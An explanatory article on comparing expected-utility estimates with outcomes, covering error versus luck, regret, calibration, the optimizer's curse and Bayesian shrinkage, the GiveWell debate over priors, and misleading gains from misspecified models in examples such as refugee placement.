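# Checking expected-utility estimates against outcomes when the model may be wrong

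## What is compared when an expected-utility estimate is checked against an outcome?

In expected utility theory, an agent choosing under uncertainty judges how likely and how good each possible outcome of each option is, then takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to pursue whatever ends one has. The theory has difficulties with infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

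An agent that follows expected-utility theory estimates how well its chosen option should do on average, and can later compare that estimate with what happened. The comparison is hard to interpret because a poor result may come from a bad estimate or from bad luck. The agent can also make a bad choice even when its estimate for the chosen option is accurate.

### A decision with three options

Suppose a planner has to decide whether to hold a concert in the open air, under a marquee or in a hall. The only thing she is unsure of is whether it will rain.

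She first needs a number for how good she considers each outcome, which decision theorists call the outcome's utility. She can assign 100 to the best outcome, a dry open-air concert, and 0 to the worst, a rained-off one. For the outcomes in between, she can use a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. She imagines a lottery between the best outcome and the worst, and asks what chance of the best would make her indifferent between the lottery and, say, a dry concert under the marquee. If the answer is 80%, the marquee concert has utility 80.

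The planner's choice of 0 and 100 was arbitrary. Calling a utility estimate "10% too high" is therefore meaningless, because the percentage would change if the zero point moved. A gap of 20 points is still meaningful here, since it is a fifth of the distance between the worst outcome and the best.

The expected utility of an option is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome in that state:

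EU(option) = P(dry) × U(option if dry) + P(rain) × U(option if rain)

The planner's model puts the probability of rain at 0.2. In fact it rains on 40% of evenings like this one.

| Option | Utility if dry | Utility if rain | Estimate (rain 0.2) | True expected utility (rain 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open air | 100 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Marquee | 80 | 50 | 74 | 68 |
| Hall | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

She books the open air because its estimate, 80, is the highest. Simeone (2026) calls this a plug-in policy in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. She calculates expected utilities as if her model's probabilities were the true ones, then picks the option with the highest result. This policy makes no allowance for the chance that the model is wrong.

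The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the word "expected" can mislead. An expectation is a weighted average, and often no single outcome could equal it. If an open-air concert yields a utility of either 100 or 0 and its expected utility is 80, the outcome will differ from the estimate every time, even if the planner's model is perfect.

### Error and luck

Three quantities are now in play. The estimate is what the planner's model gives for the option before she chooses, here 80. The true expected utility is what the option would yield on average under the process that really produces the weather, here 60. The realised utility is what she gets on the night. The shortfall is the estimate minus the realised utility, and it splits into two parts:

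shortfall = (estimate − true expected utility) + (true expected utility − realised utility)

The first bracket is error and the second is luck. If it rains, the shortfall is 80, of which 20 is error and 60 is bad luck. If it stays dry, the error is still 20, but good luck worth 40 makes the shortfall −20, and the planner concludes that she was too cautious. Only the luck changes from evening to evening, and over many evenings it averages to zero, since 0.6 × (−40) + 0.4 × 60 = 0.

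A bad result is weak evidence of a bad decision, because results also depend on luck. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a doctor recommends vaccinating a child during a smallpox outbreak, knowing that the vaccine kills about one child in a million, and the child dies. The recommendation was right given what the doctor knew, even though it was wrong in light of what happened.

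In the table, "true expected utility" is defined by the process that produces outcomes. James Smith and Robert Winkler used a different definition in a 2006 paper, reprinted in part in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). They took the true value of an option to be what an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. The analysis a client buys might cost $50,000, they wrote, while the complete one might cost millions. They also noted an objection that such a value still depends on the decision maker's state of information, so "true" may be the wrong word. Unlimited computation would correct every error in the planner's arithmetic, but it would not tell her that it rains on 40% of such evenings if her model could not represent that fact.

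Even so, the line between error and luck depends on how we describe the occasion. The chance of rain may be 0.4 among all summer evenings but 0.9 among evenings with a storm on the radar at six o'clock. Someone who had seen the radar would attribute to error much of what the planner attributes to luck. The sensible convention is to describe the occasion by what the agent knew when it chose, and to ask how often it rains on evenings that fit that description.

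### Why one outcome says little and an average says more

The agent observes one draw from a distribution whose average is the true expected utility, but never the average itself. For the open-air concert, that draw is far from the average whether or not it rains. A wet evening is only twice as likely with a 0.4 chance of rain as with a 0.2 chance, so one wet concert is weak evidence about which figure is right.

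Averaging over more concerts reduces the luck but not the error. For one open-air concert, the typical size of the luck (its standard deviation) is 49 points, compared with an error of 20. In the average over 10 independent concerts, the luck falls to about 15 points, and over 100 to about 5. After 10 concerts, the chance that at least eight stayed dry is still roughly one in six, and in that case the planner's average shortfall is zero or negative and her model looks fine. After 100 concerts, the chance of an average shortfall of zero or less is below one in ten thousand.

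By the law of large numbers, the proportion of each outcome settles near its probability as independent trials accumulate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the probability that a fair coin lands tails on 40% or fewer of its tosses as 0.377 for 10 tosses, 0.028 for 100 and less than one in a million for 1,000.

A planner can pool the shortfalls from different kinds of events, such as concerts, fairs and weddings, and if their average stays above zero over many decisions, she is overestimating. The requirement that the outcomes be independent is stricter. "Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility", an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a patient taking antibiotics: if one course fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Rainy days also tend to cluster, so ten concerts in one wet fortnight provide much less information than ten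 spread over ten summers. The entry also notes that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, if that, so some of the most important decisions have no long run to average over.

### Where the error comes from

The planner's 20-point error could have several causes. One is noise in the data. If she took her figure from 20 past evenings, she had about one chance in twenty of counting four or fewer wet ones even with a true rate of 0.4. Another is selection, because the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the rest to be overestimated, an effect Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse.

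Her model may also be misspecified, meaning that none of its parameter settings matches the process that produces outcomes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model fits past data almost perfectly and the treatment at the far end of the line looks best, but that treatment yields none of the predicted benefit. Or the model may be right but the calculation rough, which introduces approximation error. Rough calculations are hard to avoid. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates that an agent with opinions on just 50 independent yes-or-no questions faces 2^50 combinations of answers, which is over a quadrillion.

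The last source is a measured utility that differs from what the agent values. The outcomes in a decision problem have to include everything the agent cares about, but a planner who scores concerts by ticket income may also care about the neighbours' sleep. Checking estimates against outcomes may not expose this difference. If she uses ticket income both to predict and to score, the two figures can agree perfectly even when the concert keeps the neighbours awake.

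### Shortfall and regret

Regret measures how well an agent chooses. It is the utility of the best available option, or of some stated alternative policy, minus the utility obtained. A small average shortfall does not show that an agent chooses well. For example, two other planners might face the same three options and also follow the plug-in rule.

| | Open air | Marquee | Hall | Choice | Average shortfall | Average regret |
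|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected utility | 60 | 68 | 55 | | | |
| First planner's estimates | 50 | 52 | 55 | Hall | 0 | 13 |
| Second planner's estimates | 75 | 83 | 70 | Marquee | 15 | 0 |

The first planner estimates the hall's value exactly but chooses badly, because the marquee would have been worth 13 points more. Her records don't reveal the mistake, since her errors all concern options she doesn't take. The second planner overestimates every option by 15 points, so her outcomes fall short of her estimates year after year. She still chooses the best option, because adding the same error to every estimate doesn't change their ranking.

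As the second case illustrates, adding the same constant to every predicted value leaves the best-looking action unchanged. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a paper on when AI agents that use software tools should act and when they should step back, shows this in a lemma. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) examines AI systems that plan by predicting where each candidate plan will lead. Before further training, between 35% and 83% of the variance in their prediction errors came from a constant shared by all the candidates in a given situation. Training could therefore remove much of the error without changing which plan is chosen.

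The second planner's optimism is harmless, though, only if it adds the same constant to every option. Suppose someone offers her a deal with a guaranteed value of 75 to cancel the concert, and she values the offer correctly. She will turn it down for a marquee that she values at 83 but that is really worth 68.

Regret also depends partly on luck, or at least on ignorance. A planner who knew the weather in advance would hold dry concerts in the open air and wet ones in the hall, for an average of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 55 = 82. Compared with that average, even the marquee has an average regret of 14, though it is the best choice anyone could make without knowing the weather. The open air has an average regret of 22, made up of the same 14 plus 8 for choosing worse than the information allowed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) divides regret in this way for AI agents, using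 the agent's own estimated beliefs as the probabilities. If those beliefs are wrong, an agent can have no gap between belief and action and still do badly. The planner in the first table is an example, since the open air was the best choice by her own figures. The regrets of 13 and 0 in the second table leave out the 14 points because they compare true expected utilities, which don't assume that anyone knows the weather in advance.

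Shortfall is easier to measure than regret. It requires only a written prediction and one result, while regret also requires some idea of how the other options would have turned out. The concert planner can work that out from the weather, but a patient who took one drug cannot observe the effect of the other. *Agents' Last Doubt* addressed this problem by forcing different actions from the same checkpoint in a task and recording how each run ended. This still gave only one outcome per action, so the expected value of each action was not observed.

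Other writers use these words differently. Ben-Haim calls the estimate minus the value obtained "regret", which is closer to shortfall as defined here. Smith and Winkler call the shortfall with its sign reversed "postdecision surprise". Simeone uses "out-of-sample disappointment" for the probability that an option's true average utility lies below its estimate, which measures how often estimates are too high but not by how much.

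### Calibration

The planner's trouble began with a probability, which can be checked separately. Foster and Vohra, in *Calibration*, ask whether a forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain was in error if it then rains. One day is not enough to tell, but an observer can collect all the days with the same forecast and count how often it rained. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* calls a forecaster well calibrated if the long-run frequency of rain matches each probability he forecasts, so that it rains on 30% of the days he gave a 30% chance. The concert planner fails this test because it rains on 40% of the evenings she gives a 20% chance.

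Calibrated forecasters can differ in how useful they are. Simeone notes that a predictor which ignores all evidence and always reports the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. Suppose one calibrated forecaster gives 40% every evening, and another gives 10% on half the evenings and 70% on the other half. With the first, the planner always books the marquee, expects 68 and gets 68 on average. With the second, she books the open air on the 10% evenings, averaging 90, and the marquee on the 70% evenings, averaging 59, for an overall average of 74.5. Neither forecaster leads her to overestimate, but she gets 6.5 points more per concert with the second.

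Her estimates will match outcomes on average if, for each choice, the forecasts are right on average across the evenings when she makes that choice. This property is called decision calibration, and it is weaker than full calibration.

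## Why do chosen options disappoint even when every estimate is unbiased?

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero over all the occasions when the agent might make it. Decision calibration can still fail because the agent doesn't act on a fair sample of its estimates. If it always picks the option with the highest estimate, it acts on overestimates more often than on underestimates.

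Suppose a planner is choosing between two halls, each with a true expected utility of 50. Her estimate for each is equally likely to be 40 or 60, independently of the other, so both estimates are unbiased. She books the hall with the higher estimate. That estimate is 40 only when both are 40, which happens a quarter of the time, and 60 otherwise, so it averages 55. The hall she books yields 50 on average, so she overestimates it by an average of 5 points.

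### The proof

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that this happens in general. Each option has a true expected utility μ and an estimate V, and the only assumption is that each option's V averages to its μ. The *best* option is the one with the highest μ, and the *chosen* option is the one with the highest V. Errors in the estimates can change which option is chosen, but not which is best.

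1. V(chosen) ≥ V(best), because the chosen option has the highest estimate.
2. μ(chosen) ≤ μ(best), because the best option has the highest true expected utility.
3. Subtracting, V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(best) − μ(best). This holds on every occasion.
4. Averaged over the errors, the right-hand side is zero, because the best option is one fixed option with an unbiased estimate. So the left-hand side averages at least zero.

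The realised utility differs from μ(chosen) only by luck, which averages to zero, so the average shortfall is also at least zero. It is positive whenever errors might make another option look better than the best one. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) give much the same proof. It doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed, equally noisy or independent of one another.

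The reasoning in step 4 does not show that the chosen option's error also averages zero, because the option chosen varies from one occasion to the next and depends on the errors.

### How large the overestimation is

In Smith and Winkler's standard illustration, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85, so the true value falls short of the estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. According to Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, the average shortfall is 0.56 standard deviations with two options and 1.74 with fifteen. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a figure of about 2 standard deviations for thirty options. If the planner's estimates are typically off by 10 points and she compares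 thirty equally good venues, she should expect her estimate for the one she books to be about 20 points too high.

Expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values evenly and widened the gap between neighbours, which makes an estimation error less likely to change which option ranks first. The figures they first published for this exercise were wrong because of a fault in their simulation. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the right ones.

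| Gap between true values (in noise standard deviations) | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected shortfall as first published | Corrected expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The correction matters even when the options clearly differ. At a gap of 1.0, the agent finds the best option almost three times in four, yet still overestimates its choice's value by about half a standard deviation. In the first row, the overestimation is largest but the regret is zero, because no other choice would have been better.

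Correlation also affects the size of the expected disappointment. An error shared equally by all the options cannot change which one ranks first. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö report, from Smith and Winkler's analysis, that the overestimation due to selection falls as the estimates become more correlated and rises as the true values become more correlated. Highly correlated true values lie close together, so the agent's situation is closer to the top row of the table.

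### Earlier versions of the idea

The optimizer's curse closely resembles what economists call the winner's curse, which people in the oil industry encountered earlier. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that when companies bid for drilling leases of uncertain value, the company that most overestimates a lease tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. An auction selects among rival bidders, whereas the optimizer's curse affects a single agent choosing among its own estimates.

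Keith Brown pointed out in a two-page note in 1974, on the "apparent bias" of revenue estimates for capital projects, that even unbiased forecasts will look biased when compared with results if a firm carries out only the projects with high forecasts. The firm may accept every project whose forecast is above a threshold, not just the top one. *The Satisficer's Curse*, a later paper that cites Brown, is named for that case. The bias appears because, for a project of any given true value, the estimates above the threshold are higher on average than all possible estimates.

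In 1984 Harrison and March extended the argument to decisions in organisations and introduced the term "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler brought it to decision analysis, where they gave a general proof, named the effect the "optimizer's curse" and worked out a remedy. They thought the curse might help to explain why executives are sceptical of the analyses they commission. An executive who has repeatedly seen recommended projects fall short has good reason to discount the next recommendation, even if she can find no fault in it.

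### The Bayesian remedy

The remedy is to apply that discount systematically. Before looking at the estimate, the agent asks what options of this kind are usually worth. Suppose their true values vary around a mean *m* with standard deviation σ (the prior), and an estimate V has an error with standard deviation τ (the noise), with both following a normal distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value μ, given the estimate, is proportional to

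exp(−(μ − m)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(V − μ)² / 2τ²)

The first factor favours values near the prior mean and the second favours values near the estimate. The product is again a normal curve, so its mean is at its peak, where the two pulls balance:

(V − μ) / τ² = (μ − m) / σ²

Solving for μ gives the posterior mean:

posterior mean = a × V + (1 − a) × m, where a = 1 / (1 + (τ/σ)²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean. If the noise is small compared with the real differences between options, *a* is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. If the noise is as large as the real differences, *a* is one half.

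An agent that chooses the option with the highest posterior mean does not overestimate that option's value on average, provided that its prior and noise figures are right. The estimates determine which option it chooses, and the posterior mean of that option is by definition its average true value across all the cases in which those same estimates would appear. The error therefore averages zero for every possible set of estimates. An ordinary unbiased estimate averages out to the true value when the true value is held fixed. But the agent knows the estimates and not the true values when it chooses, so it needs the error to average zero with the estimates held fixed.

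Thirty options produce a much bigger overestimation than three. The formula for *a* contains no term for the number of options, but that number affects the correction through V. If noise and prior both have a standard deviation of 1, the top estimate averages 1.2 among three options and 2.9 among thirty. Halving it removes 0.6 on average in the first case and 1.4 in the second, which is the entire average overestimation in each case.

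### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every option has the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage moves every estimate towards the same mean by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. The agent chooses the same option from the list but expects less from it, so shrinkage cannot reduce regret among the listed options. The lower expectation can still change the decision if there is an offer of known value outside the list, like the planner's offer to cancel. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments after an experiment, treats reducing overestimation and reducing regret as separate goals and shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about.

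Unequal noise is another matter. Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two options:

| | Estimate | Noise (standard deviation) | a | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative option | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Well-studied option | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The speculative option is the worse choice, even though its estimate is two and a half times as high. With these noise levels, its estimate would have to be 8 for the two options to be equally good.

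The loss grows when there are many options of each kind. Suppose an agent compares thirty options whose true values all come from this same prior. It knows fifteen of them well, with a noise of 0.5, and fifteen poorly, with a noise of 2. The poorly known options are no better on average, but their estimates are spread twice as widely, so one of them has the highest estimate about 93% of the time. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, it expects a value of about 3.9 on average and gets about 0.9. If it ignored the poorly known options and picked from the rest in the same way, it would get about 1.55. If it instead shrank all thirty estimates before choosing, it would do very slightly better than that, and it would pick a well-known option about 93% of the time.

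*Decision System Engineering* describes the same reversal for admissions and hiring. A cutoff on raw scores admits too many candidates from the group with noisier scores, and those it admits are worse, while an evaluator who shrinks the scores favors the group with more precise ones. Favoring that group means missing good options in the other. In the example, the best of the thirty options is in the poorly known group half the time, and the agent nearly always passes it over because it cannot tell which one it is. Only better measurement would help. If the agent knew all thirty options as well as it knows the better-known fifteen, its choice would be worth about 1.8.

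Removing average bias from the estimates does not correct for noise, and can even make the choice worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö construct a case with ten options whose estimates have little noise but are about 2 points too high, and ten whose estimates are almost unbiased but extremely noisy. Subtracting the bias lowers the estimates in the first group, so the agent chooses a noisy option more often, and the true value of its choice falls by about 0.4.

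### When a high estimate is itself a warning

So far the agent has known which of its estimates were noisy, but often it doesn't, and then the size of an estimate is evidence about its reliability. Suppose the prior is as before, but each option has an equal chance of having a noise of 0.5 or of 5, and nothing else distinguishes them. An estimate of 2 could easily come from either kind of option, and options with that estimate have an average true value of about 0.84. An estimate of 4 almost certainly comes from the noisier kind, and options with that estimate have an average true value of less than 0.2, so the agent should prefer the option with the lower estimate.

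Denrell and Liu (2012) published a model with this property, which Liu and Tsay explain in *A normative theory of luck* (2023). In the model, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early success leads to more success, as when a popular song becomes more popular because people hear it everywhere. If people differ less in merit than in the strength of this feedback, the top performers are mostly those for whom the effect of early luck was amplified the most, and those just below them have the highest expected merit.

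Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked, on average, between 40 and 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next single. Chart positions measure popularity, not talent, so the data are better evidence about forecasting than about merit. They are still relevant to record labels, which have to forecast when they choose whom to sign. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a similar reversal in a model of repeated selection, where the average skill of the survivors can first rise and then fall.

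Simple shrinkage with a single value of *a* always leaves a higher estimate above a lower one, so it can't capture any of this. The agent needs to estimate how much the noise varies from option to option, and it may not know that either.

### Can anyone supply the prior?

The main dispute about the Bayesian adjustment is whether the data it needs are available. Chris Smith's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues against the adjustment. Smith had been the main person responsible for the cost-effectiveness models at GiveWell, which recommends charities according to how much good they do per dollar. He accepts that the adjustment may be excellent for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of their outcomes. Most charitable programmes have no such record, and some causes are too new for anyone to have collected one.

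People then fill the gap by treating unknown possibilities as equally likely or by choosing a number from intuition. As an example of the first, Smith imagines a vitamin programme that gives three times the dose used in the research. An analyst who has no idea which of two shapes the dose-response curve takes assigns each a 50% chance, when it would be better to talk to someone who knows about vitamins. As an example of the second, when asked for the probability that scientists will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime, Smith says 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. He calls the remedy a "wrong-way reduction", a term from David Chapman, because it replaces a hard problem with a tidy procedure whose inputs are at least as hard to obtain as an answer to the original problem.

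The ranking of the two options above depends on the prior standard deviation. If it is 1, the well-studied option ranks higher, by 1.6 to 1.0, and if it is 3, the speculative option does, by about 3.5 to 1.9. The two are level at exactly 1.5. An agent that can't say whether the true values of such options typically vary by 1 or by 3 can't use the formula to choose between them.

Defenders can reply that ranking options by their raw estimates also assumes a value for *a*, namely 1. That value is right only if the noise is negligible compared with the real differences between options, and few people who compare charities would say it is. A rough correction can also be better than none. If the right *a* is 0.5, an agent that uses 0.8 removes 40% of its overestimation. But if the right *a* is 0.8, an agent that uses 0.2 ends up further from the truth than it would with the raw estimates. The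 agent often doesn't need to know the prior exactly. In the example, it only has to judge whether the standard deviation is above or below 1.5.

Sometimes a usable prior also comes from an unexpected source. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 highway contracts in California, where the final costs exceeded the winning bids by $2.77 billion in total. The prior mean for a project should be the average true cost across its bidders, which nobody could have known in advance. But the state's engineers had estimated the cost of every project, and their estimates turned out to track that average closely. Shrinking the bids towards the engineers' estimates would have cut the total overrun to $0.63 billion. The test makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the noise estimate came from the same contracts. It also shows only that the state would have had more realistic expectations, not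 that it would have spent less, because nobody knows what the losing bidders would have cost.

The prior is even easier to estimate for online experiments, because a large company runs so many of them. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, estimate it from experiments at Meta and adjust the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, so that a wrong prior does less harm. An earlier paper of the same title (2025) acknowledges that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. Both papers support Smith's view of where the remedy works, because Meta has the record of past results that most charities lack.

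### Intuition, several perspectives and GiveWell's practice

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky took a position between the two camps in his 2011 essay *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He argued that estimates need adjusting towards a prior and that most people adjust far too little, but that a formal calculation can rarely do this well. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it. Smith finds this inconsistent because anyone who can describe his prior can do the calculation, while anyone who can't is using ordinary good judgement and has no reason to call it Bayesian.

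Karnofsky later recommended "cluster thinking", in which the decision-maker looks at the choice from several perspectives, notes what each recommends, and limits the influence of the uncertain ones, instead of multiplying guesses along a single chain of reasoning. A shaky argument that animal welfare matters 100,000 times as much as global poverty then gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it matters 10 times as much. Averaging the predictions of several models would not have this effect, because a model with a weight of 1% that predicts a value of 100,000 still adds 1,000 to the average and outweighs everything else.

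Shrinkage can produce a similar effect without a special rule. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, while an estimate of 100,000 with a standard error of 100,000 shrinks to about 0.00001, so the more extreme estimate counts for less. This depends on the normal prior, which gives huge true values almost no probability. If extraordinary options occasionally turn up, a realistic prior has fatter tails and shrinks large estimates much less.

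Informal judgement is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the cause that feels most promising, or the option favoured by the most models, is still selecting partly on errors. Smith grants that the curse affects informal thinking, but he expects less disappointment when people consider an opportunity from several angles. He suggests using several models, consulting experts and funding work whose results come in soon enough to test the models.

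GiveWell's treatment of deworming is an example of this compromise. The case for deworming children rests largely on follow-ups to a single study, which suggested large gains in their income as adults. The children in that study had far heavier worm infections than most children in today's programmes. GiveWell multiplies the estimated effect by 0.13 to allow for the chance that it would not replicate. If this were purely shrinkage towards a prior mean of zero, it would imply that the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.6 times that of the true effects across programmes. GiveWell looked for an explicit correction for the optimizer's curse but found none it considered promising. It has relied instead on closer scrutiny, including an independent reassessment of the deworming evidence and grants for research that might overturn its conclusions.

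Adding a second correction on top of the 0.13 could count the same doubt twice. Adjusting one programme at a time is also legitimate in principle, because the right amount of shrinkage doesn't depend on how many other programmes are being compared. It does depend on how noisy each estimate still is after scrutiny. If two programmes pass through the same checks and one remains much more uncertain, taking both figures at face value still unfairly favours the more uncertain one. The noise figure also has to cover more than a trial's margin of error, because a misspecified model can put an option at the top through an error that no margin of error includes.

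## What happens when the model behind the estimates is wrong?

More data reduces the noise in an estimate, but it doesn't remove the errors caused by a misspecified model. A model can predict past cases well, which is how people usually judge it, and still be badly wrong about the option it ranks highest.

### A good fit and a bad choice

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, gives an example in which an analyst fits a straight line to the benefit of a treatment whose dose runs from 0 to 1. The true benefit rises linearly to a peak, then falls linearly to zero at the full dose. Suppose the peak is a benefit of 100 at a dose of 0.99, and the analyst has unlimited data from randomly chosen doses. The best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of 99.5 and explains 96% of the variation in benefit, with a typical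 error of about 6 points. Because the line never turns down, the analyst recommends the full dose and predicts a benefit of 99.5, but the actual benefit at that dose is zero.

Only 1% of the past doses lay beyond the peak, so the huge errors there hardly affect the line's overall accuracy. The recommendation then moves every patient to the far end of that range. Bastani and her co-authors admit that a benefit is unlikely to collapse over such a tiny change in dose. They needed such a sharp drop because their example has only one variable. A model with dozens of variables has many rare combinations of them, and it can be very wrong for some of these without losing much overall accuracy.

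One response is to use a more flexible model, such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can approximate almost any relationship. But a flexible model fitted to limited data will also fit the noise, so analysts use regularisation, which constrains the model, for example by penalising large coefficients. Bastani and colleagues show that regularisation can produce the same illusion even when the model family includes the true relationship.

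Suppose an agency places refugees in town A or town B, and each refugee has a score x, such as a measure of schooling, that averages zero. The outcome is 10x in either town, so the choice of town makes no difference. The analyst's model allows for a difference:

predicted outcome = c₁ × t + c₂ × x + c₃ × t × x, where t is 0 in town A and 1 in town B

Almost all past refugees went to town B, where t = 1, so x and t × x are equal and the data show only that c₂ + c₃ = 10. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, splits the 10 evenly, because 5² + 5² is smaller than the sum of squares for any other split. The model then correctly predicts 10x in town B but wrongly predicts 5x in town A. For a refugee with a score of −1, it predicts −10 in town B and −5 in town A. The analyst therefore sends everyone with a below-average score to town A and expects a gain of about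 2 points per refugee, averaged over all refugees, but the true gain is zero.

With enough refugees in town A, the penalty would have little effect and the illusory gain would shrink. But Bastani and her co-authors prove that if town A is rare enough and the penalty strong enough, the model's overall prediction error can approach zero as the sample grows while the illusory gain stays above a fixed amount.

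### Why the usual checks don't help

Suppose a rule assigns an action to each person, and an analyst estimates the rule's value by averaging the model's predictions for those actions. The bias of this estimate is

bias = average of (predicted outcome − true expected outcome), taken over the actions the rule assigns

A test on held-out data averages a model's errors over the actions that people assigned in the past, rather than the actions that the decision rule selects. A model can do well on that test and still fail at decision calibration, because the rule selects the actions whose outcomes the model overpredicts.

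The estimated gain in the ridge example is false even with random assignment, a rich model family and sample splitting. Random assignment makes the past refugees in town A comparable to those in town B, but it doesn't ensure that there are many in town A. A rich model family contains the truth, but the analyst may need far more data to find it. Sample splitting means choosing the rule with a model fitted to one half of the data and scoring it with a model fitted to the other half. This removes errors that differ between the halves, so it cures the optimizer's curse when noise is the only cause, but it leaves errors that recur. An analyst who repeats the ridge regression on fresh data will get the same even division of the 10 and confirm the same false gain.

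To find out how often researchers rely on such estimates, Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fit a model to data, use it to optimise a decision and report the improvement. They used a language model to narrow 875 search results to 111, read those in full and kept 55. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate the improvement, and 35 used the same model that had produced the decision. To defend their estimates, 25 papers cited the model's accuracy and 19 cited its stability. Nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of these intervals accounted for the effect of optimisation. The survey covers one journal and includes only papers whose abstracts report an improvement. It shows that the practice is common there, but does not show how much too high any of the reported figures is.

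### A simulation with nothing to gain

The practice was also tested on a realistic problem, refugee resettlement. In 2018 a team led by Kirk Bansak proposed an algorithm that predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then places refugees to maximise total predicted employment within each location's capacity. Using model-based estimates, that team and another led by Narges Ahani reported employment gains of 22% to 75%.

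Bastani and colleagues simulated a version of this problem with 43 locations. They made each refugee's chance of employment the average of a personal figure and a location figure, so some locations were better for everyone but nobody was especially suited to a particular one. Reassigning people therefore cannot change expected employment if every location takes the same number as before. They trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimised the placement of 1,000 more, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. The estimated gains using the 2018 paper's method were around 60%.

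Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, though the authors warn that the order changes in other versions of the simulation. Scoring the placements with models trained on resampled data didn't reliably remove the bias either. The simulation shows that the method can report a large gain where none exists, but, as the authors say, it doesn't prove that the real algorithm is ineffective.

### Scoring a rule without a model

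An alternative is to use only outcomes that people actually experienced. The analyst finds the past cases in which the old procedure happened to do what the new rule would have done, and gives each one extra weight to represent similar cases in which it did something else. This is inverse probability weighting:

estimated value = (1/N) × sum of Yᵢ / pᵢ over the matching cases

N is the number of cases, including those that don't match. Yᵢ is the outcome in case i, and pᵢ is the probability that the old procedure would choose the action it took in that case. Suppose a person's outcome under the new rule would be Y. If the case matches, which happens with probability p, it contributes Y/p. Otherwise it contributes zero. Its average contribution is p × Y/p = Y, so the estimate is unbiased.

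Suppose an agency placed ten refugees by lottery, giving each an 80% chance of going to the city and a 20% chance of going to the town. A new rule would send English speakers to the city and everyone else to the town.

| Cases | Speaks English | Lottery result | New rule | Found work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Yes | City | City | Yes | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 each |
| 4 | Yes | City | City | No | 0 |
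| 5 | Yes | Town | City | Yes | 0 (no match) |
| 6–9 | No | City | Town | Two of the four | 0 (no match) |
| 10 | No | Town | Town | Yes | 1 / 0.2 = 5 |

The contributions add up to 8.75, so the estimated employment rate under the new rule is 87.5%. If the person in case 10 had not found work, the estimate would have been 37.5%.

This sensitivity to single cases is the method's main weakness. Suppose half of all refugees speak English, and under the new rule 70% of them and 40% of the others would find work. The true employment rate under the rule is then 55%, but an estimate from ten cases has a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 450 cases. With 43 equally likely locations instead of two, the old and new placements would agree for only about 23 refugees in every 1,000. In the simulation, weighting gave estimates that were right on average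 but varied too much to be very useful.

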